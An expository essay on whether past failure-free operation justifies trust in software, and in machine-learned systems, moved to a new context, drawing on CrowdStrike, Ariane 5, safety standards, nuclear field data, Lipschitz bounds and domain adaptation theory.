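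In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its Falcon security software with a new type of rule that had 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up a 21st value. The company's automated tests of the new rule type all had a wildcard in that field.

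CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the first releases of new rules to customers, one on 5 March and three in April, all of which worked as expected. Those rules had a wildcard in field 21, so the company's security program never tried to read a value for that field. On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which specified something other than a wildcard there. The program's list held only 20 values, so when it tried to read a 21st, it read other memory and crashed Windows. A separate tool had checked the new rules before their release, but it assumed that the program would supply 21 values.

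CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. According to figures cited in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), the crash had by then affected 8.5 million computers, and the estimated damage exceeded $5 billion. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but did not do the same with the rules, so it had no chance to detect the fault on a small group of computers first.

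The record before 19 July contained only four trials of whether the program could handle a new set of rules, because all the computers were using rules from the same four releases. This would be true even if 8.5 million computers had run the new version for all 136 days since the first of those releases, accumulating over 3 million years of operation. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, four successes in four trials give a 5 in 6 chance of success next time, if one knows nothing else.

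In Shaw's paraphrase, CrowdStrike's initial analysis was that the code had been fine for months and the company had only released data. The distinction between code and data matters for deciding who may release a file and how, but not for reliability. Under Strigini and Littlewood's broad definition of input, each new rules file was a new input to an unchanged program.

### A rare input in the usual setting

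The UK's air traffic control system failed in a similar way on 28 August 2023, though it was not being used in a new context. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that crossed UK airspace. Two navigation points on the route, thousands of miles apart, had the same abbreviated name. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers mistook one point for the other, could not work out the UK part of the route, and stopped. As on Ariane 5, the backup ran the same software, received the same input and stopped too.

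NATS, the company that operates the system, said that the software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans in about five years. That record came from the same job in the same place, but it was too short to rule out such a rare failure. Fifteen million independent successes show, at 99% confidence, only that the probability of failure per plan is at most about 1 in 3.3 million. At roughly 3 million plans a year, that allows almost one failure a year.

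Processing more flight plans would have strengthened the evidence, because each one was another chance to trigger the fault. But another 15 million Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about operation at the speeds Ariane 5 would reach.

### Finding the difference that matters

| Case | What changed in the context | Had the software changed too? | What could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
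| Ariane 5 | Range of inputs | Hardly | A simulated Ariane 5 flight with the real unit |
| Patriot | Running time | Yes | Tracking a simulated Scud after a day's running |
| Therac-25 | Surrounding protection | Yes | Fast editing while measuring the beam |
| CrowdStrike | Data content | No | One rule without a wildcard in field 21 |

All these tests look easy once we know which difference mattered. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in many ways, and Ariane 4's successful flights did not show that horizontal speed was the difference to worry about. To discover that before the accident, someone would have had to find the conversion in the software and work out how large the number could become on the new rocket.

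Two of the cases are partial exceptions to Littlewood and Strigini's view that software seldom fails from too much of any one thing. Ariane 5's horizontal speed was too high, and the Patriot had run for too long. But only the Patriot's performance deteriorated gradually. Ariane's conversion worked perfectly up to its limit, so an observer would have needed to record the value being converted and know the limit to see how much margin remained. CrowdStrike's engineers had nothing comparable to measure, because the difference between a wildcard and a specific rule is not one of degree.

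One could blame these failures on poor engineering as well as the change of context. CrowdStrike has since added the check that would have stopped its program from reading past the end of the list, and a similar check would have saved Ariane 5. Both systems had lacked these checks throughout their successful operation, and their owners could not have learned this from the absence of failures. Leveson and Turner criticize AECL's documentation and testing as well as its reuse of software, and they warn against attributing any accident to a single cause. The Ariane board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

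### How often moves go wrong

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often software fails in a new setting. Owners who install an old program in a new plant without trouble seldom publish a report about it. None of these investigations tried to measure a failure rate. Leveson and Turner claim only that reusing software does not guarantee safety and sometimes leads to dangerous designs.

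CrowdStrike's follow-up work gives some idea of the new uses that cause no failure and so never become news. After the crash, the company checked its other types of rule and found none that supplied the wrong number of values. Engineers could have started using a new field in any of them without causing this kind of crash.

Selective reporting also hides failures. Few people outside the University of Chicago would have heard about the Therac-20's blown fuses if the same fault had not killed patients in Texas. Many other minor failures of systems moved to new settings may have gone unreported because nothing worse followed. Bishop and Bloomfield's data on the Tropico-R telephone switch are less selective because the pair were studying its general reliability rather than a disaster, but the data cover only one product.

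To estimate fairly how often systems fail after being moved to a new setting, researchers would need a list of moves compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and they would have to count failures the same way for each. They would also have to decide which moves are alike, since installing a program in a second, nearly identical office is a much smaller change than installing it in a faster rocket.

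Suppose such a study followed 98 comparable moves and all succeeded. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the next would have a 99% chance of success. That might be enough for an accounting program but not for a rocket. This confidence would come from the other 98 moves. The failure-free record of the owner's program would add to it only if the study also showed that programs with longer records moved successfully more often. That finding would supply the principle that premise 3 requires, at least for moves like those in the study.

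## When earlier operation may count as evidence

Safety standards require a supplier who claims that a component is *proven in use* to have both a record of past operation and a reason to believe that the new use resembles the old one.

### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508 gives each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times as strict as the one below.

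The 2010 edition accepts a proven-in-use claim only for a specific configuration of a component with clearly limited functions. The supplier must document that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required level, and that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. The supplier must also analyse and test the effect of any difference. The conditions of use cover much the same things as "context" does here, including the environment, the configuration, connected systems and the people involved.

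ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, also requires an analysis of any changes to the component or its environment. It then sets a minimum number of hours without a reported failure that could have endangered anyone. The strictest of its four levels requires 1.2 billion hours and the least strict 12 million. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years. These figures correspond to a confidence of only 70%, and they depend on drivers reporting failures and the manufacturer recognising the cause. (In August 2026 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still cited the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.)

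Specialists disagree about how strict IEC 61508 is. Ladkin complains that its part on software requires only "sufficiently similar" use, while Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that the standard demands an identical system under identical conditions. Both descriptions have some basis, because the proven-in-use rules allow differences that the supplier has analysed, but calculating a failure probability from the record requires the same distribution of inputs. The standard's guidance on that calculation is in an annex that Ladkin and Littlewood call "sparse and sometimes misleading".

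### The temperature sensor in its new plant

Ladkin's hypothetical temperature sensor shows how a supplier can satisfy an assessor and still be wrong. The sensor's half-million failure-free hours come from plants that seldom reached 500°C, but the new plant reaches that temperature every day.

The new sensors also contain a newer model of peripheral chip. The chip maker provides proofs, analyses and test results to show that the new chip carries out the old instructions exactly as the old chip did. The supplier checks all this carefully, and the assessor accepts that the new use is sufficiently similar. The sensor then fails in the following way:

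1. In extreme conditions, the new chips report errors more often than the old ones did, and sometimes four at once.
2. The program records each error, but the memory set aside for this can cope with four simultaneous errors only twice.
3. The third time, the memory overflows and the program stops.

This never happened in the old plants because the operators shut them down after any such upset, and the program restarted with its memory cleared. In the new plant, the same heat counts as normal, so the plant keeps running.

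The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows. Chance cannot explain the difference from its record in the old plants, because half a million hours at that rate would have produced about 1,500 failures there.

The record was stronger than Ladkin thought. He writes that 300,000 failure-free hours support a SIL 1 claim at 90% confidence and 460,000 hours at 95%, but the correct levels are 95% and 99%, as in the table he later published with Littlewood. So the supplier had more than enough hours to support the claim at 99% confidence for the old plants, but the sensor it installed in the new one failed every fortnight.

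The supplier had thoroughly examined one difference, which was how the new chips carry out instructions. The failure came from how often those chips report errors, combined with more frequent heat and fewer restarts. Ladkin adds that the log could not be trusted to record such a failure, because the logging function was the part that failed.

Correcting the fault creates a new version of the program, which has no operating record. In Ladkin's story, the supplier separates the measuring functions from the logging functions, provides proofs and other arguments that the measuring functions work correctly, and rewrites the logging functions. A hundred new sensors then run for up to a year in plants like the new one and together accumulate half a million hours without failure. This evidence comes from the right context and supports SIL 1.

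Another customer with a similar plant then asks for SIL 2. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes 3 million failure-free hours, so the supplier is 2.5 million hours short and asks the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor who keeps fewer logs but has followed the development methods that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2. This can happen because, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the function's software meets it.

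### How similar is similar enough?

Ladkin concludes that the inputs in the old and new uses must have identical distributions. Taken literally, this would rule out every record, because even the same plant does not send a program exactly the same mix of inputs from one year to the next. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that this rule is too strict. In their view, a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability, so the old evidence is still relevant but "a little less so", though they add that it is hard to say how much less.

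A simple inequality settles part of the disagreement. Suppose that no set of inputs is more probable in the new context than in the old one by more than $\delta$. The failure region $F$ is one such set, so

$$Q(F) \le P(F) + \delta$$

where $P$ is the old operational profile and $Q$ the new one. Nearly identical profiles therefore support nearly the same bound, and Ladkin's demand is stricter than it needs to be. But $\delta$ has to be small compared with the target. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the hidden maintenance mode, the two profiles differ only in one combination of inputs. Suppose that this combination makes up 1 demand in 100 in the new use. The difference hardly matters if the target for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.1, but it is ten times too large for a target of 0.001.

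An owner could try to measure the similarity by recording inputs at the new plant before installing the program. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 demands there is of a kind missing from the old record. The owner would have to record about 4,600 demands to have a 99% chance of seeing that kind at least once. Running the program on 4,600 demands without failure would demonstrate a pfd of 0.001 directly. Recording is safer because the program does not yet control anything, but it takes just as many demands. To save time, the owner needs another source of knowledge about the new profile, such as an engineering analysis of how often each kind of emergency can occur.

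Engineers have no accepted measure of similarity for software. The density ratio, the difference $\delta$ and Bishop's counts of how often each segment of code runs are all candidates, but they can give different answers. The answer also depends on how one describes the inputs. If the sensor's supplier compares single temperature readings, the comparison shows that the new plant has more extreme ones, but not that restarts matter. To account for restarts, the supplier must treat everything the sensor receives between one start-up and the next as a single input. Hardly any two such inputs are the same, so even two identical plants would seem to have little in common. The best description captures whatever triggers the remaining faults, but nobody knows what triggers them.

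Ladkin suggests that more might be learned from an operating record by describing the program's behaviour as a sequence of function calls, estimating from the logs how often each call leads to each possible next one, and calculating the chance of reaching a dangerous failure. He leaves open whether this would work. A step that leads to failure once in a million hours would probably be missing from half a million hours of logs, so anyone using the method would need some other reason to consider such a step improbable.

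### Field experience in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have tried to estimate failure rates for digital equipment from operating experience, with limited success. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether existing records were sufficient for such estimates. The findings appeared in June 2026 as the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*.

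The analysts searched 1,580 significant-event reports that US plants submitted between 2016 and 2023. They found 43 that involved digital control systems, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. A broader industry database for 1997 to 2023 contained 636 potentially relevant events. The cause was unknown for 88.5% of the hardware events and 61.2% of the software events. An engineer who does not know what triggered a failure cannot judge whether a new plant will trigger it more often.

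The records also do not show how much failure-free operation accompanied the failures. In the first set, digital systems' share of reports quadrupled, from 5 of 364 in 2016 to 8 of 144 in 2023. The systems may have become less reliable, or plants may have installed more of them. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) note in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, a shorter account of the same work, that the databases do not consistently identify the device or record its operating hours or how many demands it received.

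A program can have a failure rate under a stated operational profile, but a general rate for "software" would average over different programs and profiles and be a poor guide to any one of them. The NRC report goes further than the argument here requires, saying that software cannot have a meaningful failure rate in the way hardware does, because a design fault stays latent until something triggers it.

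Borrowing figures from other industries is risky even for hardware. Liu and colleagues say that such data cannot be applied to nuclear plants without qualification. In estimates reproduced in the longer report, the failure probability of a processor with monthly checks was 22 times as high on offshore platforms as in nuclear plants, but that of an input module was 47 times lower. The equipment also differed, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of the environment, but they show that no single correction factor would convert the offshore figures into nuclear ones.

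The NRC also asked ten experts from several industries, at a two-day meeting, what evidence would justify trust in digital safety systems. *Software-Related Uncertainties in the Assurance of Digital Safety Systems* reports their findings. They concluded that no single kind of evidence, such as testing or an audit of the development process, is enough. They also found that the effect of a change is difficult to analyse, because this requires a complete understanding of everything the system depends on, and that the analysis gets harder as small changes accumulate. The experts recommended adding protection that does not depend on complex software when reviewers cannot show that the remaining doubts are harmless.

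### Believing that the new context is no worse

An assessor who cannot measure similarity may still have good reason to think that the new context is no harder on the system than the old one. Salako and colleagues worked out how much confidence an old record can then support. Their method treats the pfd in each context as unknown, and the assessor states a few beliefs about the two values, including a probability that the new pfd is no higher than the old. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the lowest confidence in the system's reliability in the new context that is consistent with those beliefs and the records from both contexts.

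In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach to a self-driving car that has operated in a city during winter and will continue in summer. They count driving situations, or scenarios, instead of demands. The assessor in their example has three beliefs:

- The car has an 80% chance of a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario in winter.
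- It has the same chance of being that good in summer.
- The probability that it is no worse in summer than in winter is 90%.

Many sets of detailed beliefs satisfy these three conditions. Applying the theorem means updating each set on the two failure-free records, calculating the probability that the car fails on at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000, and reporting the lowest value.

According to the paper, this confidence is 0.844 after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which it levels off. The paper reports that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so even with fairly optimistic beliefs, it takes about eight scenarios from the old context to replace one from the new.

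The reported confidence levels seem too high, however. The beliefs in the table below satisfy all three conditions.

| Possibility | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Initial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both seasons | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Always fails in winter, good in summer | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Perfect in winter, poor in summer | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
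| Poor in both seasons | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

After 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, an assessor with these beliefs would be only 85% confident that the car meets the summer target. The formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 gives the same figure. The 2026 paper omits its proof, so its figures may depend on a further assumption that it does not state. Otherwise 0.899 is not the lowest confidence that the three beliefs allow. (The exchange rate holds up better. With the beliefs in the table, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones.)

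Confidence also keeps changing as the winter record gets longer. With the same beliefs and 200 failure-free summer scenarios, it changes as follows.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 50,000 | 5% |

A moderately long winter record makes it less likely that the car is poor in both seasons. But a very long one fits best with a car that is perfect in winter, and in this table such a car is poor in summer. Salako and colleagues had already reported that a very long record from the old context eventually lowers this kind of worst-case confidence, because the stated beliefs do not rule out a system that is extremely reliable in one context and unreliable in the other.

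An assessor could rule out a car that is perfect in winter but not in summer by setting a limit on how much worse the new context can be. If the summer failure probability is at most $w$ times the winter one, then it must be zero whenever the winter one is zero. The density ratio provides such a limit when somebody knows both profiles and the new one contains no new inputs. The belief that summer is *probably* no worse does not provide one, because it doesn't restrict how much worse summer could be if the belief is wrong.

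### Fewer adverse scenarios

The most important input to the calculation is the 90% belief that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on the share of adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. They do not show how they got 90% from these shares.

Suppose that the car fails with probability $a$ in adverse scenarios and $o$ in ordinary ones, and that these probabilities are the same in both seasons. Its overall failure probability is $0.14a + 0.86o$ in winter and $0.09a + 0.91o$ in summer. Subtracting the second from the first gives

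$$0.05\,(a - o)$$

Summer is therefore no worse if and only if the car fails at least as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones. This is true however much the share of adverse scenarios falls. Even a fall to 1% of the total would be no better reason to believe that summer is safer, because that belief depends entirely on whether the scenarios people call adverse are the ones in which the system tends to fail.

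An engineer who calls rain adverse is treating it as a stress factor, and assumes that more rain makes failure more likely, just as more load does for a lever. This assumption is well founded for some failures, since heavy rain can block a sensor's view whatever the software does. But a combination of conditions that nobody considers difficult may trigger a software fault, and that combination may be more common on a bright, dry day.

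Salako and colleagues draw a similar distinction between hardware limits and software design faults. If known hardware limits make certain demands harder, and the new context has fewer of those demands, the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) should be lower there, whatever it was before. For software design faults, experience with earlier systems supports only a claim about averages. They acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong demands as "stressful", and give this as one reason for not being certain that the new context is no worse.

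A lower average pfd in the new context does not mean that a particular program is likely to be more reliable there. Suppose that 1 program in 10 has a fault that makes it fail on 1% of demands in the old context and none in the new one. All the programs also have another fault, which makes them fail on 0.05% of demands in the new context and none in the old one. The average pfd falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, but 9 out of 10 programs are less reliable after the move.

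The alarm program with two heat detectors shows how misleading a count of adverse inputs can be. The program is 80 times as likely to fail in building 2 as in building 1, because both detectors trip together more often there. Yet adverse inputs, meaning readings in which at least one detector has tripped, make up 1.99% of readings in building 1 and only 1.2% in building 2. This relative fall is slightly larger than the one from 14% to 9%, so by the same reasoning an assessor might well be 90% confident that building 2 is no worse. The calculation with $a$ and $o$ does not account for this because it assumes that the mix of adverse inputs stays the same.

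Experience of similar moves would give the belief better support. If eight comparable moves had all left the system no worse, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded would give a 90% chance that the next one will too. But this requires knowing the failure probability before and after each move, and few owners collect enough data for that. For one of their examples, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the belief on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. They also warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable result.

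### What can justify a transfer

The most complete justification is a proof that the program works correctly for every input in a stated range. The operational profile then does not matter as long as the inputs stay within that range. For the sensor, the supplier could have proved that no sequence of errors overflows the log, however many occur at once and however long the program runs. Such a proof applies in any plant, but only to the property proved. It also depends on the program running as written. Ladkin notes that the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, can introduce behaviour not in the original code, and that the processor may not do exactly what its designers intended.

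If a proof or a thorough set of tests covers only part of the possible inputs, the owner can add a mechanism that keeps the program within that part. A filter might reject any value outside the covered range, or an interlock might prevent operation in an untested mode. This helps only if the system can do something safe instead. Ariane 5's navigation unit responded to an out-of-range number by shutting down in flight.

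A limit on how long the sensor ran between restarts might have helped, but limits on single values would not have, since 500°C was within its range. If the new plant had restarted the sensor every day during its cooler hours, each restart would have cleared the log, as restarts after an upset did in the old plants. To do this, the owner would only have had to notice that the old plants restarted the sensor after extreme heat and the new plant did not, without knowing about the fault.

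Noticing such differences is the purpose of a difference analysis. For every part of the context, someone asks what will change, which of the program's inputs or stored data this affects, and whether the code still handles them correctly. The analysis is easier if the program consists of parts that cannot interfere with each other, because a change that affects only one part leaves the evidence about the others intact. This is why Ladkin's supplier separated measuring from logging. But people can analyse only the dependencies they know about. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, it took a jammer to reveal that a program depended on GPS signals.

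Tests aimed at the differences between the old and new conditions can reveal what the analysis has missed. If the supplier had run one sensor with the new chips for ten weeks under the new plant's daily cycle of heat, without restarting it, the fault would almost certainly have appeared. Testing ten sensors for one week each would have been less certain to reveal it, even though the total hours are the same, because the program fails only after the third burst of errors since its last restart. A short test of this kind can rule out a failure rate as high as one every two weeks, but supporting a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 hours would still take hundreds of thousands of hours in the new conditions, unless other evidence reduces the number.

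An owner can also introduce the system gradually, first running it alongside the existing equipment without letting it control anything, then giving it control in one place, and then in more. Each stage provides evidence from the new context and limits the damage a failure can do. If each stage increases the total operation in the new context by a tenth, Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior beliefs would give it about a 91% chance of passing without failure. If each stage doubles the total, the chance is only 50%. A cautious expansion is therefore slow at first, unless proofs or tests justify a faster start.

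Gradual introduction does not protect against faults that depend on the calendar, such as the leap-day fault, or on a rare event that affects every site at once. To guard against these faults, an owner needs protection that does not rely on the same program, as the NRC's experts recommended. For the sensor, this could be a simple thermostat wired directly to the plant's shutdown switch.

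## Whether the argument holds for machine-learned systems

People wrote the rules that the fire alarm, the rocket's navigation unit and the temperature sensor follow. In a machine-learned system, a computer works out the rule from examples. Many such systems are *neural networks*, which are long formulas that can have billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the outputs closely match the examples.

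Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, describe a network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway. A camera on the wing takes colour pictures of 360 × 200 pixels. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, and it estimates from each picture how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. As the aircraft drifts sideways, this distance changes smoothly, and so should the network's estimate. In this respect the network looks more like the loaded lever than the faulty relief valve.

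The first three premises of the argument apply to this network as they do to any program. Premise 4 is that digital systems usually lack the continuity that could connect one context with another, but this network seems to have it.

### How steep a network can be

Most standard network layers satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a change of input can change the output. Because each layer passes its output to the next, a network made only of such layers satisfies one too, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit $L$ for the whole network. The product can grow very fast. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, $L$ is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

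A network that sorts images into classes computes a score for each class and chooses the highest. Call the gap between the two highest scores the *margin*, $m$. Brau and colleagues show that no change to the image smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the choice. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the possibility that one score falls while the other rises.

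*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) includes an example in which multiplying the limits of the layers gives an $L$ of about 236. Suppose a network with this $L$ reads grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1. If the margin on a tested image is 2, then $r$ is about 0.006. One brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers only the tested image and those that differ from it by one level in one or two pixels. These are about 1.2 million of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible images. Brightening the whole image by one level, which nobody would notice, is a change of 0.11, or about 18 times $r$.

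Better estimates of $L$ help, but not enough. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* calculates a separate limit on $L$ for the region around each image, which made the guaranteed distances 6.14 times larger on average. With that increase, the guarantee in the example would still cover only a third of that change in brightness.

The true limit may be far lower than the product. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with the steepest slope they found at sampled inputs. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. They also trained a small network with two inputs, whose whole input range they could sample densely. The product was 389, while the steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points across the range.

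Khromov and Singh conclude that the sampled slope is usually close to the one that matters in practice. They searched for steeper slopes in a related network, ResNet18, by blending the images at which it was steepest, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is encouraging, but the network may still be steeper at inputs outside the sample. An assessor who uses the steepest sampled slope to predict behaviour in a new context is still relying on the record from the old one.

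Engineers can instead build a network so that $L$ is 1 from the start. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this method to networks with billions of adjustable numbers and reports guarantees on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of up to 36/255 and up to 1. In Khromov and Singh's version, an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers. Brightening it by one level in 255 is a change of about 1.5, which is outside both guarantees.

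These guarantees were developed to counter deliberate distortions, too small to see, that make a network choose the wrong class. They are useful for that purpose, but a different camera or city will usually change a picture far more than these distortions do. Brau and colleagues also stress that the guarantee covers the stability of the network's answer, not its correctness. If the network is wrong about a picture, the guarantee means only that it will also be wrong about very similar ones.

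A large margin on its own is not a sign of safety either. According to Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than one with a controlled $L$ and still lose it after a much smaller change to the input. Engineers who examined the space shuttle's O-rings could see damage that had stopped short of disaster. A network's margin seems to give a similar warning, but without a known $L$ it does not show how close the network is to an error.

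### Where the jumps come back

Even if a network's scores change smoothly with its input, the decisions based on them can change abruptly. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a specialist when a network's risk score for eye disease is 0.5 or more. Two almost identical photographs may score 0.499 and 0.501, and only the second patient is referred. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier cannot be continuous if it can give more than one answer.

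With text, the input itself changes in jumps. "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" differ by one short word, and there is no sentence halfway between them. A language network breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The network may be continuous in those numbers, but a user can only change whole tokens. Continuity therefore does not show how the network will behave on the next possible input, just as it did not for the relief valve that took whole-number pressures.

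Many language networks also contain *attention* layers, which compare tokens by multiplying one part of the input by another. Networks built around these layers are called *transformers*. The slope of a product such as $x^2$ is $2x$, which grows without limit, and for a similar reason no single $L$ works for every input to a standard attention layer. Researchers have designed substitute layers that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees as large as those of older image networks.

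Premise 4 therefore needs a different justification for neural networks. For ordinary programs, the justification is that they usually lack continuity. Many networks are continuous, but their slope is either unknown or too steep for success on one input to be much evidence about how they will handle the inputs in a new context.

### A rule learned from the old context

In other ways, moving a learned system to a new context is harder to justify than moving ordinary software. The strongest justification for moving a program is a proof that it meets its specification for every input in the new range. It is easy to state that the taxiing aircraft must stay within a certain distance of the centreline, but nobody can write down which combinations of 216,000 pixel values show a nose wheel two metres to the left. Engineers train a network because they cannot write that rule, so they have no complete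 specification to check the network against.

Faults in a network are also hard to locate. Bishop's method for adjusting a reliability bound compares how often each segment of code runs in the old context and the new one. A simple image network does nearly the same multiplications for every picture, so each segment runs equally often in both contexts. The adjustment factor would therefore be 1, leaving the bound unchanged, even if the new context made the network useless. Reading the code doesn't show how the network handles a new condition either, because no particular line deals with fog or wet tarmac.

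The greatest difference is that the old context shaped the rule a machine-learned system follows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink in a photograph was good evidence of cancer, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse on photographs from the same source. If a clinic uses the network before any doctor has examined the patient, the photographs will not contain this evidence.

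Repairing a program after each failure tends to leave in place the faults that the old profile rarely triggers. Training has a similar effect all at once, because it reduces common errors more than rare ones. The ink example is worse, because the network's good record and its later failure had the same cause.

### What theory says about a new domain

Researchers in *domain adaptation* study what happens when a learned rule moves from one source of data to another. Their best-known result is due to Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates it in a form equivalent to

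$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon(h)$ is the share of inputs on which the rule $h$ gives the wrong answer. The other two terms need more explanation:

- $D$ is the *divergence*. Take any two rules that the network could have learned, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old domain and in the new one. $D$ is the largest difference for any pair, following the definition in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021). (Versions of the bound with a factor of ½ before $D$ define it as twice this difference.)
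- $\lambda$ is the *joint error*. For each available rule, add its error in the old domain to its error in the new one. $\lambda$ is the smallest total. Call the rule that achieves it $h^*$.

In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $D$ higher than in the old domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding $D$ to the corresponding error rates gives the bound.

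A simplified version of the ink example illustrates the terms. Suppose that a network can detect only whether a photograph contains ink, and that half the photographs at each of three hospitals contain it. The network trains on photographs from hospital A, where surgeons circle the cancers, so it learns that ink means cancer. Surgeons at hospital B circle the harmless lesions instead, while those at hospital C circle the cancers, as at A.

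The rule is always right at A and C and always wrong at B. Yet $D$ is zero for both moves, because photographs with and without ink are equally common at all three hospitals. The moves differ in $\lambda$, which is 0 for the move to C. It is 1 for the move to B, because any rule that uses only ink loses as much accuracy at B as it gains at A.

The photographs from B and C are indistinguishable to this network, so no analysis of the photographs alone can reveal $\lambda$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the new domain. Estimating it therefore requires photographs from the new hospital together with their true diagnoses. But once they are available, counting the network's errors is simpler than using the bound. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) says that people typically assume $\lambda$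 is small but should not ignore it.

Suppose the network can also see the lesions, and that their appearance always reveals whether they are cancerous. A rule based on appearance is then right at both A and B, so $\lambda$ falls to 0. But the appearance rule and the ink rule never disagree at A and always disagree at B, so $D$ is 1. Although one can in principle estimate $D$ without any diagnoses, a value of 1 still allows the network to be wrong every time at B.

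This can easily happen with large networks. If two of the rules a network could learn disagree on every picture from a new camera and on no others, $D$ is 1. The density-ratio bound has the same weakness, because inputs that never occurred in the old context add their full probability to it.

### Fifty networks with the same record

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether networks with equal records in one context perform equally well in another. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs by the same method, changing only the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They then tested every copy on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings.

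| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (spread) | BiT: average accuracy (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, and the distortions are at their strongest setting.

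The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of which copies would be most accurate on photographs with a given distortion. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. Many different rules fit the training data and the usual test equally well, and chance determines which one the network learns.

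This is an experimental example of premise 3. The toy alarm showed that the same record is compatible with two different reliabilities in a new building. In this experiment, 50 networks had nearly the same record but performed differently in the new conditions.

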